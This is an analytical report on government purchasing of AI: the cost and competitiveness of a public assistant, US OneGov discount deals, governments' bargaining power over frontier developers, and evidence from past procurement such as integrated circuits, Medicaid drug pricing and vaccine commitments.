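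The gap may be larger in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

If government officials took six months to test and approve each new model, a four-month lag would become ten months. Even that wouldn't matter much to someone who wants help with a letter or a tax form. It would matter more to people who use agents for difficult work, and they are among the developers' most valuable customers.

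The lag could also grow. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. A public assistant with millions of users could collect such feedback too, but if it followed Proton's example, it would do so only from people who consented to share it.

### What it would cost to run

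The strongest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. According to Tunguz (2026), Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the larger version of Apertus. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of seven Nvidia B200 processors.

The cost per person could still be modest. Suppose a government rents 256 B200 processors at $4 an hour each, for a total of about $9 million a year. Suppose also that the model produces 1,000 tokens a second on each processor, a tenth of the speed Nam assumed for a much smaller model in the estimate for South Korea. With the same assumptions about busy periods, the processors could serve about 1.8 million people who ask four short questions a day, at roughly $5 per person per year. If people wanted longer answers and also gave an agent one task a day, the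 processors could serve about 140,000 people, at $63 each per year.

These prices and speeds are illustrative, and the totals leave out staff, security and the computing power needed to read long documents. But even $63 is far below the $240 list price of a year of ChatGPT Plus. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a public assistant for ordinary use, though a free service for people who run agents all day would cost much more.

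### Relying on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which many governments would find awkward. A government that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send anyone's conversations to China. But the model may reflect the Chinese state's views, as DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan suggest, or have security flaws that are hard to find. The developer could also stop publishing its weights, in which case the government would keep its current model but fall further behind each month.

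More training could correct some of the political slant. A government could also choose an open-weight model from another country, such as one of the Google models that Singapore has adapted, and accept somewhat weaker answers. For everyday questions, that tradeoff might be worthwhile if residents trusted the assistant more.

### Getting people to switch

Chile's public pharmacies attracted few customers even though their prices were two-thirds lower, and a public assistant can't undercut a free one. People are also used to the assistant they have, which may remember their earlier conversations and connect to their email and files. They would have little reason to switch to a slightly worse product on a separate government website.

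A public assistant would have to offer something that free commercial versions don't, such as freedom from advertisements, higher usage limits, stronger privacy or the ability to complete an application for benefits. It would also do better inside an app people already use. South Korea is about to test this with one of its free assistants, which will open inside the messaging app KakaoTalk. If millions of people use it regularly, OpenAI and Google might respond by raising the limits on their free versions or showing fewer advertisements in South Korea.

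It is less clear that a public assistant would lead private developers to make their models safer. Most people can't tell how carefully a developer has tested its model, so they are unlikely to switch assistants for that reason. More competition could even encourage developers to release models sooner. A public operator that published its test results would make comparison easier, but journalists and regulators would probably use the results more than ordinary users would.

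A public assistant would also put more pressure on some developers than on others. OpenAI has the most to lose if one becomes popular, because it earns billions of dollars from advertising to people who use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by use. To compete for those customers, a government would have to sell businesses access to its model as well as give residents a chatbot.

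## How much bargaining power does a government have over a frontier developer?

As a customer, a government has less bargaining power over OpenAI or Anthropic than its size suggests. Licences for two million US officials at the normal price would make up less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI now gives those licences away. A government has more influence if its contract helps the developer win other customers, or if it can do the developer more harm than cancelling an order would. The US government can do both, while a country like Malta can do much less of either.

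### When a developer accepts a condition

A government can make a contract conditional on the developer changing how it builds, tests or releases its models. A developer that agrees gains the profit from the contract. It may also gain a credential, because other customers may trust it more if the government chose it. Tillipman expects a credential from government testing to matter a great deal to public buyers, because most agencies can't assess for themselves how well a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks.

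Complying costs money for staff, testing and record-keeping. The developer then has to choose between changing the product for everyone, which may lose it some commercial customers, and maintaining a separate version for the government. It will pick the cheaper of the two. It therefore accepts the condition if:

*contract profit + value of the credential > cost of complying + the smaller of (business lost elsewhere, cost of a separate version)*

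A change made for a government reaches other customers only if a separate government version would cost the developer more than the business it would lose by changing the product for everyone.

In an invented example, a government wants to test each new model for several weeks before anyone can use it. The contract would earn the developer $40 million a year in profit, and the credential is worth another $20 million. Complying costs $15 million. If all customers have to wait for the tests, the developer loses $30 million of business to faster rivals. If only the government waits, the developer has to spend $35 million running an older, tested model alongside the new one.

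| Case | Total gain | Cost if everyone waits | Cost of a separate version | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $60 million | $45 million | $50 million | Delays the model for everyone |
| Waiting loses $36 million of business, not $30 million | $60 million | $51 million | $50 million | Delays it only for the government |
| Contract profit is $24 million, not $40 million | $44 million | $45 million | $50 million | Refuses the contract |

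An extra $6 million of lost business is enough to leave only the government benefiting from testing. In the last case, the government might have caused the refusal itself by negotiating a discount. A government that uses its bargaining power to get a low price has less left to secure safety conditions.

The cost of a separate version also depends on what the developer has already built. After Section 508, a US law on disability access, required agencies to buy accessible technology, sellers of office technology found it cheaper to make one accessible product for everyone. But Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes Claude for Government, a version that meets strict federal security standards and has nearly the same features as the commercial one. Because this separate service already exists, Anthropic could add some government conditions to it fairly cheaply without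 changing the product for other customers.

The model doesn't account for a developer's principles. A developer may refuse a profitable contract because it thinks a condition is wrong, or accept an unprofitable one because it already wanted to make the change it required. Neither side can calculate the amounts in the model precisely, and the value of a credential is the hardest to estimate.

### The dollar deals and what replaced them

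GSA, the US federal purchasing agency, negotiates with technology companies through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025, OpenAI announced in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, for $1 for a year. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the previous government price was $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

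Two weeks later, GSA (2025) announced that Google would charge even less, at 47 cents per agency. Anthropic charged $1 per user, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging by use, at a discount. GSA's *Buy SI*, a page named after the US government's new term "super intelligence", listed these prices in late November 2026:

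| Product | Price | Available until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage | December 2028 | All levels of US government |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage | January 2029 | All levels of US government |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

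Paying by use can cost an agency less than the old price of $191 a year. At half price and with no licence fee, ChatGPT is cheaper for anyone who uses less than $382 worth of tokens a year at list prices, or about $32 a month. Officials who run AI agents could easily use more. Wilkinson (2026) notes in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that charging by use makes bills hard to predict. A Forrester analyst warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

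GSA says its AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion and given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The claimed saving is $400 per employee, more than twice the old annual price of a ChatGPT licence. The total presumably includes savings on several products for the same person, and it may include savings on licences that agencies would never have bought at full price.

GSA obtained some terms besides the discount. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists a review after one year, a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, and "most-favored pricing", which generally means a promise that comparable customers won't get a better price. This protects the government, but it can also make a seller reluctant to offer anyone else a bigger discount, since it would have to offer the government the same.

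### The government's share of developers' revenue

Two million licences, slightly fewer than the number of federal civilian workers, would cost $360 million a year at OpenAI's normal price of $15 a month. That would add about 0.7% to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion in late November, according to The Wall Street Journal. If all 23 million federal, state, local and tribal workers eligible for the offer had a licence at that price, the total would be about $4.1 billion a year, or 8% of OpenAI's revenue.

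Usage could eventually matter much more than licences. Suppose two million officials each use $40 worth of tokens a month at list prices. After the discount, OpenAI would receive $480 million a year, or about 1% of its revenue. If the officials came to rely on agents and used ten times as much, that would rise to $4.8 billion, or nearly 10%. OpenAI would then find it much harder to walk away from the deal, but so would the agencies whose work depended on those agents.

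Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the normal price, agencies would pay the other 60%, or $1.5 billion. Anthropic doesn't state what period the saving covers. If it covers the whole agreement, which lasts roughly 27 months, agencies would pay about $670 million a year, or 0.8% of Anthropic's revenue. If it covers a single year, the share is 1.9%.

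Anthropic has bigger customers than the government. Sacra reports that the five largest accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each, though none exceeded 10%. The government's share will also shrink if Anthropic's other sales keep growing quickly. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). But Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A long government contract would be worth more to Anthropic if it could no longer count on finding new customers.

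Military contracts are larger than the dollar deals but still small relative to developers' revenue. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* describes OpenAI's first Pentagon contract, a one-year pilot worth $200 million, or 0.4% of OpenAI's current revenue. Total federal AI spending is hard to establish because GSA's announcements give savings rather than spending, and agencies buy a lot of AI inside other companies' products. These estimates therefore probably miss some public money that reaches developers indirectly.

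Revenue also understates the Pentagon's influence. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) argues that its requirements can in practice become rules well beyond military systems. A company that wants to sell AI to defence contractors has to consider the Pentagon's terms even if its own Pentagon contract is small.

### Why developers sell at a loss

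A dollar can't cover the cost of running ChatGPT for a whole agency, so a company that makes such an offer must expect some other benefit, and several are plausible.

A government's bargaining power comes partly from the reputation its contracts can give a developer. A bank or hospital may find it easier to trust an assistant that federal agencies already use. Quartz describes the Pentagon contract as a "beachhead" and the wider set of OneGov discounts as a fight for market share, in which low entry prices may lead to higher switching costs later. Officials who learn to use one assistant at work may also choose it at home or in their next job.

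Political goodwill probably matters too, since the same government decides on regulation, export controls and lawsuits. A nearly free product lets an administration announce large savings. Constellation Research's *LLMs on sale* attributes the low prices mainly to a race for users and concern about headlines, and says this concern gives GSA some leverage. It predicted headlines accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gouging the government once the $1 offers ended. A company that wants to avoid such headlines has a reason to keep its renewal price moderate.

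These offers carry a risk for the developer too. Constellation Research notes that large companies may demand similar prices. OpenAI could lose more from a small discount for its business customers than from a free product for federal agencies. A 2% price cut on $50 billion of annual sales would cost it $1 billion a year.

### How a free offer weakens the buyer

A free offer can make it harder for a buyer to threaten to leave, because it encourages people to build their work around a product before anyone has agreed on a price.

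A hypothetical agency has 10,000 employees, each of whom would need ten hours to move files, rebuild automated tasks and learn another assistant. At $50 an hour, switching would cost the agency $5 million in staff time. Its current supplier could therefore charge up to $5 million more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving. That is $500 per employee, or almost three years of licence fees at $15 a month.

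In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Tillipman calls this dependence "behavioral" lock-in. An agency might be technically able to replace Claude with Gemini, but most people keep what they have because switching is a nuisance. She warned in her research paper on the discounts that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". The main US purchasing rules contain a similar warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win a customer and recover the money later.

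Staff may also keep using an assistant after their agency cancels the contract, but on personal accounts that lack the contract's protections for government data. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved.

The renewals only partly support Tillipman's warning. Prices rose when OpenAI's and Anthropic's offers ended, and GSA announced the new Claude terms four days before the old ones expired. But both companies still gave large discounts lasting more than two years. Several rivals were selling to the same agencies for less than a dollar, which must have made it harder to demand full price. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can test different companies' models, so some officials can compare them before they commit.

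The new agreements have no minimum purchase, so agencies can reduce their use of ChatGPT or stop using it whenever they like. But this also means the government has not promised OpenAI any revenue in return for accepting a condition. A government that wanted more than a discount could guarantee spending if the developer accepted outside testing or published more about its models. It would do best to settle those terms, and the price after any free period, before its staff start using the product.

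### What a small country can offer

As a source of revenue, Malta has almost no bargaining power with OpenAI. At list price, the subscriptions it has given out so far are worth at most about $7.7 million a year, which OpenAI earns in under an hour and a half. At the same price, a year of subscriptions for every resident would bring in about as much as OpenAI earns in a day.

As the first country to sign, Malta could offer OpenAI publicity, which may have been worth much more to the company than the subscription fees. Malta could therefore probably have obtained conditions that were easy for OpenAI to accept, such as publishing the main terms or reporting how many people use the service. It had little chance of getting OpenAI to change how it trains or releases models for everyone.

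A country has this kind of influence mainly before the developer announces the partnership. Once OpenAI has one such partnership as an example, a second small country offers it less that is new. When Malta's first free subscriptions run out in 2027, its government will also face residents who are used to the paid version and may want the state to keep paying for it.

South Korea has a stronger bargaining position because it can turn to domestic suppliers, even if their services prove worse than ChatGPT. A country that prefers to buy from a frontier developer can still get better terms if the developer believes the country has a usable alternative.

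### Several governments buying together

Small countries can gain bargaining power by pooling their demand, but the pool has to be large. Twenty countries with as many subscribers each as Malta would spend about $154 million a year at list price, or 0.3% of OpenAI's revenue. A group of larger countries that bought 20 million subscriptions would spend $4.8 billion, or close to 10% of revenue. If the group negotiated an 80% discount, its share would fall to just under 2%.

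Governments acting together may gain more bargaining power from agreeing on a common condition than from the extra revenue they offer. In the invented example above, delaying a model for everyone cost the developer $45 million. A small country whose contract offered $3 million in profit and credential value could not persuade it alone. Twenty such countries would offer $60 million, which would be enough if they all asked for the same tests. If each wanted different tests, the developer would have to pay for twenty sets and might refuse them all.

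Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, made a similar argument about US agencies. According to FedScoop, she said that buying separately leads to duplication and inconsistent terms, and that the government loses leverage because it doesn't negotiate with its full weight. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates one set of terms, which addresses part of this problem. But OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* specifies that each agency places and pays for its own order, so GSA negotiates without a pooled commitment to buy.

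Joint purchasing is harder between countries because they have different languages, privacy laws and views on what an assistant should refuse to do. A developer could also break up the group by offering one member a better deal, especially if contracts are secret. A practical compromise would be for governments to agree on a few shared conditions, such as access for outside testers, and negotiate price and services separately.

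### Powers that ordinary customers lack

A company that dislikes Anthropic's terms can stop buying Claude, but the US government can also stop many other organisations from using it. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

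Export rules can do even more damage. In June, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models became available again. At Anthropic's October revenue, an order that stopped half its sales for two weeks would cost it about $1.6 billion. That is slightly more than agencies would pay under its entire new agreement, if the estimated saving covers the full term.

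Such an order may also influence companies it doesn't name. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the intervention would have a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if it feared losing billions of dollars in the same way.

Developers also need permits for data centres and power supplies. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, EconoTimes reports. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, equal to more than five years of revenue at the October rate. A long permit delay could leave a developer paying for chips it can't use. But the government buying the AI often isn't the one that grants the permit, since American states and towns control much of the planning process.

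The possibility of a law can make developers more willing to agree to milder terms. Tillipman points out that accepting a voluntary scheme is a company's best argument against a compulsory one.

Developers also have political power. A draft 2026 US executive order asked them to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Technology leaders objected, and the version Trump signed reduced this to 30 days. The most prominent objection was that the draft would slow American companies in their race with China. That argument is persuasive only if the government wants those companies to stay ahead.

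Because of these powers, a developer may accept a condition that costs more than the contract is worth if it expects the government to punish a refusal. This strengthens the government's position but also makes a contract less attractive, since a company that accepts one demand may still be punished for refusing the next. Anthropic's filing lists changes in the government's view of the company among the risks of selling to public agencies.

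Most governments can't make threats of this kind against an American developer. Malta can't restrict exports of ChatGPT, and losing the Maltese market would barely affect OpenAI. Buying American AI also exposes other countries to decisions made in Washington. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June, customers everywhere lost access, regardless of their contracts.

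## What has public purchasing done to innovation, prices and competition?

Public purchasing has led firms to do more research, hire more people and sell more new products, but it has also raised prices for other buyers. The gains tend to be largest when a firm lacks something the government can supply, such as a first big customer, proof that will convince investors, or data nobody else has. Frontier developers already have customers and investors, which makes much of this evidence more relevant to their smaller rivals than to them.

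### Early integrated circuits

The best-known success is the integrated circuit, a chip that holds many electronic components. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959. The first ones cost too much for most commercial products, but missiles and spacecraft needed light, reliable parts. In FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), the historian Leslie Berlin says that the US Department of Defense "was willing to pay almost anything" for such a circuit.

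In 1962, NASA chose Fairchild's integrated circuits for a prototype of the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. The Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer programme used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, which comes to between $4 million and $6 million. By 1965, Minuteman was the largest single buyer of integrated circuits.

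The website History of Computer Communications gives the government's share of sales in these years. The column for other buyers is the difference between the first two columns.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | US government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
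| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought more circuits every year, but its share fell because private sales grew faster. The average price of a circuit dropped from about $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, according to John Tilton's 1971 study of the semiconductor industry. Manufacturers got better at making the chips as they made more of them, and each price cut opened new commercial uses.

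Historians give the government a lot of credit for the integrated circuit, though they differ on how much. The policy researcher Anna Slomovic, quoted by FedTech, thinks the Apollo and Minuteman decisions moved the technology into large-scale production. The economist David Mowery, cited in Belenzon and Cioaca's *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (2021), goes further and calls the missile contract the "prize" that led Texas Instruments to develop the integrated circuit at all.

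Nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchases. Commercial buyers would presumably have wanted small, reliable circuits eventually, so the government may only have brought mass production forward by some years. This is also a single case, which people remember because it went well. Studies that compare many firms or places are a better guide to what purchasing usually does.

### Buying high-tech products

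If a government buys more advanced products, firms have a larger market for new inventions and so more reason to do research. In *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016) tested this idea on US states between 1999 and 2009. They used records of about 21.5 million federal contract actions to calculate how much of the federal spending in each state went to high-tech industries. They excluded contracts that paid for research directly, to measure the effect of demand alone.

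For every dollar of purchasing that the government moved from other industries to high-tech ones, without increasing total public spending, firms in the state spent 21 cents more of their own money on research.

States with strong technology firms may attract both high-tech contracts and private research, which would produce the same pattern. To test for this, Slavtchev and Wiederhold looked at changes in which states had senators on the committee that controls federal spending. These senators tend to bring home visible projects such as large building works, which changes the mix of purchases for reasons unrelated to local research. The result held up, but a powerful senator may bring a state other benefits that also affect research, and state-level data can't show which firms responded. The researchers also warn that high-tech products may suit an agency's needs less well, a drawback they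 didn't measure.

### The hope of a larger contract

A research contract can be worth much more to a firm than the payment, because the government may later buy the finished product from the same firm without holding a competition. Economists Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca call this "guaranteed demand". The firms in their sample received an average of $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in the purchases that tend to follow them.

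In 2021, SpaceX won the only development contract in NASA's competition to build a Moon lander. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, then offered to put in up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition, because the winner could expect billions of dollars of later business.

*Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) matched $4.2 trillion of US government contracts to data on 4,520 publicly traded firms from 1980 to 2015. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, reports that an extra $10 million in research contracts led a firm to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research. The firm's scientists also published 3% more papers, and it employed 12% more renowned scientists. The contracts had no effect on patents.

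Firms that win contracts may have been about to expand their research anyway. The study therefore used changes in contracts that had little to do with any one firm's prospects, such as unexpected increases in agencies' budgets and the cuts at the end of the Cold War. Its main weakness is that no contract states the promise of later purchases, so the researchers had to infer it. They found the effect mainly in large firms that could manufacture what they invented, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

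The effect has weakened over time. US reforms in the 1980s and 1990s pushed agencies to buy more commercial products and to separate research contracts from production contracts. This made purchasing more competitive but gave firms less reason to invest their own money early on. A government can't easily have both competition and early private investment, because a firm that expects to compete again for the production contract has less to gain from winning the research contract.

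### Asking for results instead of a product

The way a government describes what it wants can matter as much as the amount it spends. In 2009, Germany changed its law so that public bodies could ask for innovation when choosing a supplier. A town that might once have asked for 280 street lights with 70-watt sodium lamps could now ask bidders to light 18 streets to a certain brightness with 85% less energy, and let them choose the method.

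Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2020), in *Public Procurement of Innovation*, studied 3,410 German firms after the reform. According to an earlier version of the paper, firms whose public contracts included innovation earned 8.7 percentage points more of their turnover from new products than similar firms. Ordinary public contracts had no such effect.

Most of these products were new to the firm but already available elsewhere. Czarnitzki and colleagues found no clear effect on products that were new to the market. Officials often avoid unproven technology because they get the blame if it fails, while others benefit if it succeeds. The researchers also couldn't tell whether private customers bought more, and some of the extra turnover must have come from the government's own purchases. Only about 100 firms in the sample had contracts of this type.

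A newer German study, *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms' Innovation Performance Heterogeneity* (Krieger, Strecke and Prüfer, 2026), suggests that some public contracts may reduce innovation. It followed 4,675 firms between 2012 and 2019. After a firm won a government contract awarded on price alone, its turnover was 11.7% lower from new products and 4.7% higher from established ones. Firms that can win contracts by offering existing products at a low price have little reason to develop new ones.

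Adding criteria such as quality or environmental impact was associated with more innovation until the list grew too long. Innovation then fell, perhaps because firms put their effort into meeting formal requirements. The study's rounded coefficients imply that even at the best list length, winners were only about as innovative as they would have been without the contract. Krieger and colleagues don't claim that the contracts caused these differences. They also measured the criteria by counting words, although a short list can still be demanding.

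The most convincing evidence on this question comes from the US Air Force. It used to ask small companies applying for its grants for specific things, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Both types of competition ran at the same time and used the same selection process.

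*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, so a firm couldn't easily manipulate its score to get above the cutoff. The main results cover 2,283 firms that had never won one of these awards before.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Average rate in the sample |
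|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the grant scheme | +11.4 percentage points | About 17% |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 percentage points | About 7% |
| Later patent | +8.9 percentage points | About 11% |

Winning a narrowly specified award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same scheme, a form of lock-in that the Air Force wanted to avoid.

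Open competitions attracted younger firms, which might have done better regardless of what the Air Force asked for. But according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the difference also appeared among 507 firms that had applied to both types of competition. The open awards seem to have worked partly because firms knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force hadn't considered. A start-up could then show investors that a very large customer was interested.

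These results are strongest for firms close to the cutoff, and patents and investment are only rough measures of useful innovation. Howell and colleagues also studied small companies, for which an early award can change what investors think. OpenAI's investors would learn very little from an award.

### Growth among Brazilian suppliers

Public contracts can help ordinary firms as well as high-tech ones. *Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) compared firms that won federal contracts in Brazil from 2004 to 2010 with firms that bid for them and lost. It linked the contracts to employment records for all the country's registered firms.

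Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points in that quarter. Of the new hires, 93% had been unemployed or working in the informal sector, so the winners weren't mainly taking workers from other registered firms. The gains lasted well beyond the contracts, partly because the winners won more auctions and entered other markets. *Procuring Firm Growth*, a later summary by Ferraz, adds that private sales didn't fall and that firms didn't become dependent on government work.

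Comparing winners with losing bidders overstates how much the economy gained if the losers shrank because they lost. The study also concerns small and medium-sized firms that could have sold more if they had found more customers, whereas frontier developers are spending heavily on computing power to keep up with demand.

### Police data and facial recognition in China

The closest evidence on AI companies comes from China, where police forces buy facial-recognition software. These contracts can give a company access to surveillance video as well as money. The company can train its software on the video and use what it learns in commercial products, such as systems that let customers pay with their face.

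Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the effect of the data companies get through government contracts from the effect of the money. They collected information on China's facial-recognition companies and their police contracts, and measured how much video each police agency could record. They compared what companies produced after contracts with agencies that had a lot of video and after contracts with agencies that had little.

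Companies with data-rich police contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor ones. Both groups had gained a police customer, so the prestige of a government contract can't easily explain the difference. But agencies with many cameras might have differed in other ways, such as requesting more difficult software that taught the company more. The amount of software is also a poor measure of its quality. SCCEI's *Has Access to Government Data Given China's AI Firms an Innovation Edge?*, a Stanford University policy brief, credits government data with helping Chinese firms become world leaders in commercial facial recognition.

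A companion study, *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that police bought more facial-recognition AI after local political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also developed more products for both the government and private customers. The purchases succeeded by the usual measures of innovation policy, but they also made repression easier, which is a good reason not to judge public purchasing by innovation alone.

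Data might also be the most useful thing a government can offer a frontier developer. These companies have already trained their models on much of the public internet, but they lack large collections of tax cases, medical records or examples of how officials resolve benefits disputes. Access to these could be worth more to them than a few hundred million dollars in licence fees.

The case is weaker than for facial recognition, though. Police video is almost exactly the data a company needs to train software that recognises faces in a shop, while tax files would improve only a small part of what ChatGPT or Claude does. Most people would also object to a company training on their medical records. A government could offer narrower access under strict rules, but it would have to decide whether a better price or a safer model was worth the loss of privacy.

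### Higher drug prices for other buyers

A government can raise prices for private customers by tying what it pays to what they pay. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, pays for prescription drugs at a discount to the average private price. If Medicaid buys a large share of a drug, the manufacturer can gain by charging private customers more, because Medicaid's price rises too.

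Suppose a drug costs $10 a month and Medicaid gets a 15% discount. With 50 private patients and 50 Medicaid patients, the manufacturer earns $500 a month from the first group and $425 from the second. If it raises the price to $12 and loses ten private patients, its private revenue falls to $480, but its Medicaid revenue rises to $510 because Medicaid now pays $10.20 per patient. The manufacturer earns $65 more a month, while the remaining private patients pay 20% more and the other ten go without the drug.

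*The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement* (Duggan and Scott Morton, 2006) studied the 200 best-selling drugs in the United States in 1997 and 2002. When Medicaid's share of a drug's sales was 10 percentage points higher, the drug's average price was 7% to 10% higher. Manufacturers with large sales to Medicaid were also more likely to introduce new versions of newer drugs, which let them set a new price. The drugs that Medicaid patients need might cost more for other reasons, which statistical controls can't completely rule out.

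The US government's current AI deals work in a similar way. Federal agencies pay a set percentage of the list price for usage of ChatGPT and Claude, so they pay more if the list price goes up. This gives the developers almost no reason to raise prices for everyone, because so little of their revenue comes from government. The incentive would be stronger if public bodies became a large share of their customers. A government could avoid the problem by agreeing a fixed price per token, or a limit on how fast the price can rise.

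### Contracts with only one bidder

Government contracts often attract little competition. Kang and Miller (2022), in *Winning by Default*, studied why US federal contracts receive so few bids, often only one. They used data on information technology and telecommunications contracts to estimate a model in which an agency spends effort to find each extra bidder and then negotiates the terms.

One study found that extra bidders save the government less than one might expect, because officials can negotiate away much of a seller's potential profit and the sellers available for a given project tend to be similar. An agency that stops after finding one or two suitable companies may therefore be acting sensibly rather than lazily or corruptly.

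This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions and concerns the cost of a single project, not the later cost of lock-in. Only a few companies make frontier AI models, so an agency can't find many more bidders by searching harder. But a few bidders can still compete fiercely, as the offers of less than a dollar per agency showed.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

A government can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that companies don't make enough of. Economists call this an advance market commitment. It suits products that many people need but can't afford, because companies won't invest in them without some assurance of sales. Unlike with a research grant, the government pays nothing if no company delivers.

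The first large test was a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy it for poor countries through Gavi, an international vaccine organisation. A manufacturer had to promise to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, far below the price in rich countries. In return, it received an extra $3.50 per dose until its share of the fund ran out.

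Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to supply each year. The target was 200 million, so a company that promised 30 million could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million, on top of the ordinary price. GSK and Pfizer both signed up on these terms in 2010. The bonus rewarded them for building factories early, and the price limit stopped them from charging more once countries depended on the vaccine.

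Kremer, Levin and Snyder (*Advance Market Commitments*, 2020) report that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. There was no comparable group of countries without the commitment, so it is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. GSK and Pfizer already had vaccines for rich countries in late-stage development, so the commitment probably did more to increase supply than to prompt invention. Kremer had also promoted the idea for years, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

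A government couldn't use this method to get a better general assistant, because companies are already competing to build one. It could use the method for something the market neglects, such as an assistant that works as well in Maltese as in English. The government would need a clear test of success that a poor product couldn't pass. Such a test is harder to design for an assistant than for a vaccine, which has to get through clinical trials.

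### What applies to companies with huge private demand

Government purchases of integrated circuits in the 1960s are a poor guide to what governments can achieve by buying from OpenAI or Anthropic today. The US government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962 and still accounted for 37% of sales in 1968. It would have to spend about $18 billion a year to account for even 37% of OpenAI's revenue. Frontier developers also don't need a government to pay for early production.

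The studies of corporate research support a similar conclusion. If Cioaca's estimate applied to OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract, the company would have added about $106 million to its own research spending, less than it earns in a day. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the contract was a pilot and OpenAI has a much larger private market to aim for.

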